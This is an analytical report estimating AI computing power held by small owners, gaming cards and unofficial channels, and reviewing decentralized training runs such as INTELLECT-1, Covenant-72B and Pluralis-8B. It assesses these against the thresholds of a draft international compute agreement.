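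Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the owners in the last row only by type. The most important are probably "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. There are dozens of them, and they may own most of the NVIDIA computing power that Epoch cannot assign. Other owners include companies that buy their own chips to control their data, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Government-backed national projects made up about 15% of NVIDIA's AI sales in 2025, but companies, often the same neoclouds, seem to own most of that hardware.

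A few figures narrow down the remainder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data repeats CoreWeave's claim to be larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 hold at most 0.85 million H100-equivalents, or fewer than 57,000 each on average. The carmaker Tesla reported having 120,000.

Another part of the remainder is probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses court cases and press investigations to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered the country in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they would fall under "everyone else" in ownership figures based on official sales.

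Subtracting the 15 neoclouds, Tesla and the median estimate for China leaves about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This is a rough figure because CoreWeave may have been comparing electrical power instead of chips, and the estimate for China could be off by a factor of two. But it is close to the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for after further research.

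A remainder includes the errors in every figure subtracted to reach it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly, which had inflated the "other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That was 5% of the world total but nearly a third of the current remainder. If the hyperscalers' true share were 66% or 76% instead of 71%, the remainder would be a million higher or lower, respectively.

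The official and unofficial figures for China add up to an estimated 1.4 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and China could declare any number in that range without contradicting Epoch's data. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to estimate the country's stock from the demand for AI services. This method requires an assumption about what fraction of all installed chips is operating at a given moment, which the article puts at 10 to 30%. Each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than Tesla's entire stock.

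Data on who owns chips do not show which country the chips are in, because American companies run many data centres abroad. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports Epoch estimates that more than 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. That would leave fewer than 10 million H100-equivalents in all other countries combined in mid-2026. Small holdings could make up a much larger share of the total in a country with no hyperscaler campus than they do worldwide.

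### What ownership shares imply about cluster size

The 1.7 million H100-equivalents could be 170 clusters of 10,000 chips, which satellites and electricity records would probably reveal. They could also be 1,700 clusters of 1,000, 17,000 clusters of 100, or about 106,000 clusters of 16. Clusters of 16 would not have to register under the MIRI draft. Real holdings are a mixture, and no ownership figure shows the proportions.

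Worldwide, 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are large enough for 100 chips, and many of them hold no AI chips. It would be surprising if 17,000 of them each held a cluster of about 100, so clusters of that size or larger probably average more than 100 chips. This rough check does not help with cabinets of 8 or 16 chips, which are too small to appear in such a count.

Large owners have small sites too. Besides its two giant data centres in Memphis, xAI reportedly built one in Atlanta with about 12,000 chips, and a hyperscaler may keep a few hundred in a regional facility. The owner could easily declare these chips because it keeps central records. If it left one of these sites off its list, discovering the omission would be about as hard as finding a start-up's server room.

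Small users, by contrast, often rent chips rather than own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million were operating at the time. Meta's and Google's recommendation systems and thousands of companies use the rest, but many of those companies rent their capacity. If a start-up rents 64 chips from Amazon, Epoch counts the chips as Amazon's. A register based on ownership would do the same, and the start-up would have no chips to declare.

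The evidence about the direction of change is better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025. Companies' share of total performance rose rapidly, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The largest machine in March 2025 had 200,000 chips. But the dataset excludes small holdings by design, such as a department's two servers, so it cannot show whether they have become more or less common.

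### A rough sum for gaming cards

No official count of gaming cards exists. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year before the end of 2022, mostly for games. It gives no source, and many of those chips would be too slow to matter for AI. NVIDIA's RTX cards, sold since 2018, are a better starting point because they have circuits for matrix arithmetic. NVIDIA said about 100 million of them were in use at the start of 2024.

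The mix of models matters as much as the total number of cards. Steam, a large online games shop, surveys its customers' computers every month. Mid-range cards such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060 and their laptop versions regularly rank highest, while the RTX 4090 has appeared on about 1% of machines. The table divides 100 million cards into classes, using assumed numbers guided by the survey and speeds rounded from NVIDIA's specifications. The last column is the number of cards multiplied by their TPP and divided by the H100's 15,840.

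| Class of card | Examples | Assumed number | Typical TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range, including most laptops | RTX 3060, RTX 4060 | 70 million | 900 | 4.0 million |
| Upper mid-range | RTX 3070, RTX 4070 | 25 million | 1,800 | 2.8 million |
| High end | RTX 4080, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | 5 million | 4,000 | 1.3 million |
| Total | | 100 million | | 8.1 million |

The total is equivalent to about two-fifths of the data-centre chips sold by the end of 2025, or a quarter of the stock in mid-2026. It is more than twice the 3.4 million H100-equivalents held by unlisted owners. If 70 million cards are still in use with an average TPP of 1,000, the total falls to 4.4 million H100-equivalents. If the number in use has grown to 150 million and newer models have raised the average to 1,800, it rises to 17 million.

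Half of the computing power is in the slowest class. It would take about 200 average cards to match 16 H100s. The high-end class has 5% of the cards but about a sixth of the computing power. The survey can be used to check the figure for that class. Steam had about 132 million monthly users in 2021, so a 1% share would mean 1.3 million RTX 4090s. That one model would then account for 440,000 H100-equivalents, not far below xAI's whole stock at the end of 2025.

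Some biases raise the estimate and others lower it. NVIDIA does not explain how it decides that a card is still in use, and an RTX card from 2018 may be sitting unused. Laptop cards are slower than the desktop versions because they have less power and cooling. Steam's survey is voluntary, covers people who play games, and counts computers instead of owners. Some owners have several cards, and an internet café may have dozens, so there are fewer owners than cards. But the sum leaves out gaming cards from AMD and Intel and everything NVIDIA has added to the base since early 2024, which lowers the estimate.

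Peak speed also overstates the usefulness of gaming cards. Epoch's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve when it runs an AI agent with a long context, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that NVIDIA's recent Blackwell generation provides about 73% of the world's capacity on this index but only 50% of its peak speed. All other data-centre chips therefore supply half the peak speed but just over a quarter of the capacity. Gaming cards have less memory than the older data-centre chips and lack their fast links, so they would probably provide even less capacity for their peak speed. The index is a modelled estimate, and when Epoch tested one Blackwell system, it reached about half the predicted rate.

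Many of these computers are also switched off for most of the day. A declaration lists hardware whether or not it is running, but the downtime greatly reduces what the cards could contribute to a shared training run.

### Workstations and desktop machines with shared memory

Design studios and engineering firms buy a professional version of the same cards. NVIDIA reported about $7 billion of revenue from its professional visualisation division over the four financial years to January 2025. Workstation cards list at very roughly a dollar per point of TPP, so $7 billion would buy about 440,000 H100-equivalents at 15,840 points each. The division also sells laptop chips and software, and dealers add their own margin, so anything from 200,000 to 1 million is plausible. Business purchases leave better records than household ones, but many of these cards are installed one or two to a desk.

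Desktop machines whose processors share one large pool of memory are harder to estimate. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer for AI developers released in 2025, has 128 GB of this shared memory. Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB in the same year. Neither company publishes unit sales for these products, so no total is possible.

The Mac Studio is no faster than a mid-range gaming card by the TPP measure, and dozens of them would stay under the MIRI draft's speed limit. But three Mac Studios with 512 GB each have 1,536 GB of memory, which is above the draft's limit of 1,280 GB. They could form a covered cluster if that limit includes memory that the graphics processor shares with the rest of the computer, but not if it includes only high-bandwidth memory.

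### Consumer cards in data centres

Cards do not always stay in the category where they were sold. CoreWeave, now the largest neocloud, is one example. At the end of 2022 it had 17,000 graphics processors and 10 megawatts of capacity, or about 588 watts per processor. Epoch infers from this low figure that the fleet mixed data-centre chips with RTX cards. When the company added H100s over the next two years, its capacity grew by about 1,470 watts per new chip. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave retired half of the early fleet during 2023, but there is no evidence of where those processors went.

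The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that workshops in China were stripping thousands of NVIDIA gaming cards and mounting the processors on new boards for AI work, a few months after the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China. Even 10,000 RTX 4090s would equal only 3,300 H100-equivalents, or about 0.04% of the estimated gaming stock. The known cases show that conversion is practical and commercially worthwhile under some conditions, but not that it has moved a significant part of the consumer pool. Sales records would still list a converted card as a gaming product, even if it was now in a server rack.

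### Second-hand and idle chips

The flow of used data-centre chips should increase as the first large purchases age. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales figures gives a chip's likely working life as three to six years. Epoch's AI chip production data include an estimate of 147,645 A100s sold in the first quarter of 2022 (range 113,000 to 191,000). Those chips would reach the end of their working life between 2025 and 2028.

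Epoch does not adjust its totals for retirements, reasoning that newer chips far outweigh older ones. That is reasonable for the world stock, since the A100s from that quarter equal only about 47,000 H100-equivalents. A count of small holdings depends more on the number of chips and where they go. Split into groups of 16, that quarter's A100s would make about 9,200 holdings, each exempt under the MIRI draft. Buyers of used chips are also more likely than the original buyers to be small firms.

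The market in 2026 has probably slowed this flow. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave will retire no chips this year because demand for older ones is strong, and it reports that hourly chip rental prices have risen about 30%.

Estimates of idle capacity rest mostly on assumptions. In December 2025 Epoch suggested that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods, but gave no measurement. ChinaTalk based the figures for China in its calculation on conversations and the common view in the literature. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused after a wave of speculative construction. That claim has no published method and predates the shortage of 2026.

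CoreWeave's accounts allow a better check on a commercial cloud. Epoch multiplied its estimate of the company's chips by typical rental prices and assumed that customers rented 80% of the capacity. This gave revenue of $4.9 billion for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. However, customers may leave rented chips idle, and CoreWeave's long contracts with large developers make it unlike a university laboratory. There is no comparable figure for universities and small firms, whose machines are the most likely to sit unused at night.

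### The estimates side by side

The categories below overlap, so their figures should not be added together. For example, the category of unlisted owners includes most of the chips that entered China outside official channels, and second-hand chips may belong to any kind of owner.

| Category | Estimated size (H100-equivalents) | Quality of the source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-centre AI chips sold | 20 million at the end of 2025; about 31 million in mid-2026 | Good for NVIDIA, weaker for Amazon and Huawei | Around 1.5 times either way for most individual estimates |
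| Unlisted owners | 3.4 million at the end of 2025 | A remainder after subtraction | A single correction moved it by 1 million |
| Unlisted owners, excluding the next 15 neoclouds, Tesla and unofficial stock in China | About 1.7 million | Rough subtraction | No information on cluster size |
| Chips in China outside official channels | 0.66 million | Court cases and press reports | 0.29 to 1.6 million |
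| Gaming cards (NVIDIA RTX only) | About 8 million | Company statement, voluntary survey and assumed mix | 4 to 17 million |
| Workstation cards | About 0.4 million | Revenue divided by a rough price | 0.2 to 1 million |
| Desktop machines with large shared memory | Unknown | No published unit sales | Cannot be bounded |
| Gaming cards moved into servers | Thousands of cards reported | Press reports and one company's early fleet | Total unknown |
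| Second-hand data-centre chips | Unknown; A100s from one quarter of 2022 equal 0.05 million | Sales estimate, with no record of resale | Depends on when first owners sell |
| Idle chips | Unknown | Assumptions and one commercial check | Assumed operating share of 10 to 30% in China; about 80% rented at CoreWeave |

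## Experiments in training models on scattered hardware

Gaming cards may have about 8 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity, and small owners of data-centre chips perhaps another 1.7 million. That capacity matters to an agreement on training only if scattered machines can train one model together. Since 2020, companies, academics and volunteers have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters this way. Most of the larger runs used servers full of data-centre chips. Home graphics cards have done much less, so only a few of the runs are evidence about consumer holdings.

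### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In each step of training a language model, the chips process a batch of text and calculate gradients, the proposed changes to every parameter that would help the model predict that text better. The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism, which gives each machine a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The machines have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies of the model would diverge.

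Each exchange includes one number for every parameter, so the traffic grows with the model's size. Epoch AI uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained in about 235,000 steps. A home internet connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At that speed, with 32 bits per number, sending the gradients and receiving the average would take about eight days per step, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange to ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

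Data centres use special networks to link chips quickly. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, links between chips in one server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and links between neighbouring servers carry tens of gigabytes per second. Volunteers' connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. A signal's round trip between two homes takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with a few millionths of a second in a data centre.

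Ordinary training software also waits at every step for all the machines to finish. Hardware fails often enough to make this a nuisance even in a single data center. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. It could restart from a saved copy each time because it owned the machines and had spares. Volunteers may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

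### How published methods reduce the traffic

The most common remedy is to let each node work alone for longer between exchanges. In DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, every node starts from the same copy of the model, takes many training steps on its own data, and then shares the difference between its new copy and the starting point. The nodes average these differences, update the shared model and begin another round. Epoch reports that the developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while the chips continue to compute.

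Nodes can also send less in each exchange by rounding every number to a few bits or by sending only the largest changes. The Covenant-72B run, described below, did both. Each node sent the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed for the uncompressed numbers, a 146-fold reduction. The node recorded what it had left out and added most of it to its next update, so that small changes eventually got through.

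Both methods require every node to hold the whole model, which rules out most gaming cards for anything large. Pipeline parallelism instead divides the model's layers among the machines. One machine runs the first few layers on a piece of text and sends its results to a machine with the next few layers, and so on to the end. Corrections then travel back along the same route. This method suits larger models better in one respect, because they need less bandwidth for the same amount of computing. Doubling a model's width, the length of the list of numbers that passes between layers for each piece of text, doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, which halves the bandwidth needed per unit of computing.

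Pipeline parallelism also weakens the memory limit that MIRI added in 2026, which assumes that each site holds a full copy of the model. If the layers are split across sites, a larger model needs more sites but no more memory at each one.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its main training, is even easier to spread across scattered hardware. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and further training makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. The machines that generate attempts don't need to communicate with each other. They download the model, run it and send back text, while a central group of chips updates the parameters. They can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so work doesn't stop during downloads.

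### Runs on data-centre chips

Prime Intellect, a company that pools computing power from many suppliers, trained a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1 in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the run. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers with eight H100s each. At most 14 servers, or 112 chips, took part at once, in up to eight data centres on three continents. The run took 42 days and used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train the model on a trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text.

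Each server trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then exchanged its changes to the model in 8-bit form. When all the servers were in the United States, a typical exchange took 103 seconds, so the chips spent 96% of their time computing. When the servers were spread around the world, it took 469 seconds, and the share fell to 83%. Servers joined and left without much trouble, but when four out of 12 disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

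INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, which were trained on the same number of tokens in a conventional data centre, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. The comparison is loose because the training data differed, but INTELLECT-1's score was clearly not far from those of other models its size.

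The run illustrates how an exclusion threshold can fail when owners below it combine their chips. A server with eight H100s is half the MIRI limit, so an owner with just one such server would have nothing to declare. But the run was six times the size at which the draft requires a developer to report its plans.

Another company, Nous Research, has trained a larger model, Consilience 40B, with 40 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares a checkpoint (a saved copy) from Consilience's first run with other models. The checkpoint had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at roughly six operations per parameter per token. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and did worse than INTELLECT-1 on every test in the comparison. The training data or the model's design could explain this as easily as the slow connections.

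Participants in the Consilience run needed the organisers' approval. Neither Epoch nor Lidin and colleagues identify the participants' hardware, but the training method gives every node a full copy of the model. The model's 40 billion parameters take up 80 GB at 16-bit precision, before counting the other values that training requires, while an RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. Participants must have used data-centre chips or machines with several cards, so the run is poor evidence about ordinary gaming computers.

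Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues completed by March 2026, is the largest model trained over the internet with results published in this detail. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone could join the training without approval. Participants registered on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and earned rewards for useful work. A validator tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they improved the model, and chose up to 20 contributors per round.

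Entry to Covenant-72B was open, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, NVIDIA data-centre chips about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Participants needed a server of that class because, at 32-bit precision, the parameters and the running averages that the training software keeps for them would occupy about 860 GB. Eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the MIRI limit. Every participant would therefore have had to declare its server under the draft, whereas not every participant in INTELLECT-1 would have.

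At least 70 participants contributed to the run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, over connections limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on tests of common sense such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and training recipes explain most of the differences, and acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

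0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters with China Mobile by July 2025. Its press release appeared in the week that Covenant-72B attracted attention. The release mentions connections of 1 gigabit per second, which the company's technology chief calls "standard consumer bandwidth", but this does not mean that the hardware was consumer-grade. The company also said it had begun to retrain the model in public and promised to release the parameters and test results. Until it does, its claim is weaker evidence than the runs whose models other people can download and test.

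*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) distinguishes projects like these, in which a community pools machines, from scattered training inside a single organisation. Its examples are INTELLECT-1 for the first and Meta's Llama 3 for the second. Google's work is also of the second kind. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* described a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips no longer wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result.

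Google trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on its own data-centre chips, called TPUs. With eight groups of chips, the models matched ordinary training on average test scores. Google also mixed two types of TPU in one run and found no loss of quality, although the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest. It then tested adding groups for part of a run, as an owner might do with chips that are idle at night. Quadrupling the number of groups in this way cut training time to 62% of the original.

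Google simulated failures among as many as 2.4 million chips but used only about a thousand real ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that adjusts to failures. The work shows that a large owner can combine different chips in different places, but it did not involve home graphics cards or strangers' machines.

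### Runs with volunteers and home graphics cards

Volunteers trained models on consumer hardware before any of these companies did. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a community that finished a training run in 22 days. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, NVIDIA's leading data-centre chips of 2017. Eight V100s are about as fast as one H100, so the volunteers did the work of roughly four H100s.

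INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect completed in May 2025, involved many more machines but required less of each one. The company used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch counts over 800 nodes that generated attempts at problems, and together they used four times as much computing power as the chips that updated the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how the company checked the attempts, including how each machine had computed and sampled them, so that it could accept work from machines it did not trust.

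Epoch's count does not separate gaming cards from data-centre chips. QwQ-32B takes up about 64 GB at 16-bit precision, so a node would need at least three RTX 4090s or a compressed copy of the model. Someone with a single gaming card would have struggled to take part, but a design studio or small laboratory with a multi-card workstation could have managed. Under the MIRI draft, such a run would count as post-training, and most of the computing would happen on machines that only run the model.

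Pluralis Research has done the most with consumer graphics cards. According to Epoch, by the end of 2025 it had trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the layers split among nodes, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers. Epoch does not identify the hardware used in either run. Avraham and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, describe a third run, Pluralis-8B, in much more detail. In mid-2026, it trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Over that time, 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them consumer cards on ordinary internet connections.

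The system divided the model into seven stages of about 1.2 billion parameters each, small enough to fit on a gaming card. Several machines held copies of each stage. Coordinating computers, which needed no graphics card, sent each piece of text through one machine per stage and gave more work to faster machines. Pluralis compressed the results that passed between stages about a hundredfold. Every 20 steps, machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so averaging all of them took 400 steps.

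Contributors could leave at any time. Despite 669 recorded arrivals and 607 departures, the model learned almost as well as a conventionally trained one. In smaller experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, training tolerated tenfold differences in speed between machines. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

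Contributors could use their home cards only for the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on cloud machines with fast connections, and the last stage needed the most computing power. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, because a volunteer who left mid-calculation would have spoiled the result for everyone else. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralized in this respect, though they want later versions to work without a central operator.

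Contributors also needed a connection of at least 200 Mbps with a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. In simulations at 50 and 100 Mbps, averaging failed more often. Epoch puts the typical home upload speed at 60 Mbps, less than a third of the requirement, so many households with a suitable card could not have joined.

Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that the pooled machines could theoretically perform. If Pluralis counted speed at 16-bit precision, these figures imply a pool of about 41 H100-equivalents, roughly 1/200,000 of the estimated capacity of gaming cards worldwide. The pool was 63% as efficient as H100s in a data centre, so about 26 H100s in one room could have done the same work in the same time.

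Training Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the MIRI draft's reporting threshold for developers. A contributor with one gaming card would have held about 2% of the chips that the draft allows without a declaration. The run is the best evidence so far that people can train a model of reportable size mainly on machines that no baseline declaration would list.

The table lists the main runs. FLOP figures other than INTELLECT-1's come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

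| Run | Date | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) | Participants | Hardware | Could one gaming card take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 30 contributors, up to 14 servers at once | H100s in data centres | No |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | Post-training of an existing model | Over 800 nodes | Mix unknown | Probably not without compression |
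| Consilience 40B, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants | Unknown, but large memory | No |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, about 17 per round | Servers with eight or more B200s | No |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | April 2026 | 2 to 9 billion | Up to 3 × 10²² | One company | Google's own TPUs | No |
| Pluralis-8B | Mid-2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes | Mostly home cards, plus the company's cloud machines | Yes, with a fast connection |

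### What scattering costs

Each published efficiency figure measures only part of the efficiency lost by training on scattered hardware. INTELLECT-1's 83% and Covenant-72B's 94.5% are the share of time chips spent computing instead of waiting. They do not measure how much the model learned from each operation, which scattered training can also reduce.

When nodes train alone for many steps, their copies of the model diverge slightly, and averaging them wastes some of the progress. Charles and colleagues measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Epoch interprets their results as showing that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting the training computation 1.5-fold. If INTELLECT-1 lost that much as well as 17% of its time, it achieved about 55% of what the same chips could have in one building. The true figure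 could be higher or lower, since INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 nodes and used its own settings.

Google's 2026 results suggest a smaller loss. Its 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests when trained in eight groups, and 70.1% with ordinary training. In the same experiments, a model trained with about a twentieth of the computation scored 60.1%. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of computation, a 1.5-fold cut would lower the score by about 1.4 points, well above the 0.3-point gap Google found. However, Google exchanged part of the model at every step over fast links, completing a full cycle every 24 steps. A volunteer network that communicates less often would probably not do as well.

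Open participation adds another kind of waste. In each round of Covenant-72B's training, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates, but only 16.9 had theirs used. The rest were discarded because they failed checks, scored poorly or exceeded the cap of 20. About 30% of the submitted work therefore had no effect on the model, and the 94.5% figure does not include this loss. Participation was also lower than expected, so the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

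Pluralis's 63% is the broadest measure of speed because it compares the text the pool processed with the theoretical capacity of its machines. It includes the effects of slow links, machines leaving the pool and the poorer performance of home cards, but not any loss in learning, which seems to have been small.

### How large the networks are

In December 2025, the largest active network Epoch could find was Covenant AI's Templar, which was training Covenant-72B. Epoch put its speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It estimated that a frontier data centre, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, could sustain about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly 300 times as much. The largest scattered training runs at the time had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional runs, such as xAI's for Grok 4.

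The gap in speed was probably wider than 300-fold. Epoch's figure for Templar is close to the theoretical 8-bit speed of 195 B200s, the number that an average of 24.4 participants with eight chips each would have had. But for the Microsoft site, Epoch assumed that the chips would reach 30% of their theoretical speed. Applying the same 30% to Templar makes the gap about 1,000-fold. Lidin and colleagues report how much text each participant processed per round, which works out at about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a full round of 20 participants, less than a tenth of Epoch's figure. Using this output makes the gap nearly 4,000-fold.

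A network thousands of times slower than the frontier may still matter to an agreement with low limits. At 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, Templar could reach the MIRI draft's reporting level of 10²² FLOP in about a day and a half, and its prohibition level of 10²⁴ in about five months. Pluralis-8B ran at about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, it would take 13 days to reach the reporting level and more than three and a half years to reach the prohibition level.

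### The promoters' case and the doubts

The people who build these networks mostly want to reduce a few large companies' control over AI. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that open models are the best counterweight to closed ones, but that the developers of open models don't have enough computing power. They think pooled hardware could provide it if contributors received the right rewards. They point out that Bitcoin's network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. Avraham and colleagues have a similar aim, and designed their system so that no participant ever holds the complete model. They hope contributors could then own the model jointly and earn money from it.

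Jake Brukhman, an investor in cryptocurrency projects, goes further in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). He describes decentralized networks as a third competitor to the United States and China that is closing the gap faster than either. He considers the major objections about feasibility, cost and scale already answered. But his account of the Pluralis run is inaccurate. He mentions thousands of graphics processors, whereas Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributor nodes. He also places the run entirely outside corporate data centres, although Pluralis used cloud machines for the first and last stages.

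Epoch concludes that slow connections are unlikely to limit the size of scattered runs soon, because developers have not yet combined all the available methods. It is less sure that anyone can collect enough machines, which depends more on growth rates and incentives than on engineering. It also points out that many of the methods remain untested at scale or in combination, and that frontier companies have little reason to train over the internet when they can afford more efficient data centres. Prime Intellect used a centralized cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training run than INTELLECT-2.

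Even owners who want to cooperate on training face practical obstacles. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, an October 2026 survey, considers how universities and other institutions could train models on their underused chips. Their machines are behind firewalls, run incompatible software and include many kinds of graphics processor, and no single operator controls them all. Such dispersed stocks would be hard to count in a baseline declaration, and they are also awkward to combine.

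A government pooling its own small sites would avoid several of these problems. It could install the same software everywhere, choose matching chips, pay for faster connections and skip the checks on untrusted strangers. Google's experiment, which had a single owner and good links, is closer to that case than the volunteer runs are. A government would find home cards harder to use, because it would need either to get their owners to cooperate or to buy enough cards to build its own clusters.

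## How large a training run pooled small holdings could support

Completed training runs over the internet have used at most about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, with about 20 servers working at once. Claims about what thousands of small holdings could do together rest on trends, simulations and arithmetic. Other people can download and test a finished model, but nobody can test a forecast until someone builds the network, and until then an error of a factor of ten may go unnoticed.

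Simulation results also depend heavily on assumptions about the connections. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates the largest run possible with the GTX 580, the gaming card that researchers used in 2012 to train AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model. The estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP in three months on 16 million cards, enough for a model as big as GPT-4. But the simulator models ideal conditions, with links dozens of times faster than a home connection. The result describes a data centre that a very rich laboratory could have built in 2012, and is not evidence that the same number of cards spread across homes could support such a run.

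### Epoch's forecast

Epoch AI published the most thorough forecast in December 2025, after looking at more than 100 papers. It found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs were growing about fivefold a year. Decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but they would catch up around the middle of 2031 if both trends held.

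Epoch argues that slow connections would not prevent this, starting from INTELLECT-1, which used only two basic methods of reducing traffic. Heavier compression could in theory allow a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the training text in step with the model, so computation grows with the square of the model's size, in this case 64 times. Overlapping communication with computing might double the model's size again, for another factor of four. Together these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, a thirtieth of the computation for Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch wrote. The rest would have to come from less tested methods.

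The other technical problem is a loss of quality. Epoch starts from the 1.5-fold loss at eight nodes and assumes the same loss for every further eightfold increase. Ten thousand is about 8 to the power of 4.4, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6, so a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times the computation of a centralized one. Epoch calls this a naive estimate. A developer could make up for the loss with more chips or a longer run.

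Epoch considers whether anyone could gather enough machines by looking at three existing pools. One is the world's stock of AI chips, a small part of which would match the biggest data centre. But Epoch doubts that a project could reach more than a fraction of the idle chips, and does not estimate the size of that fraction.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the runs behind GPT-4 and Llama 3. This assumes that every machine would train a model at full speed. At 30% of full speed, a typical assumption for data centres, the total falls to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before any loss from spreading the work across scattered machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025)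 puts the peak at 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors. It treats the total as a rough order of magnitude and warns against translating it directly into AI training, which is a very different workload.

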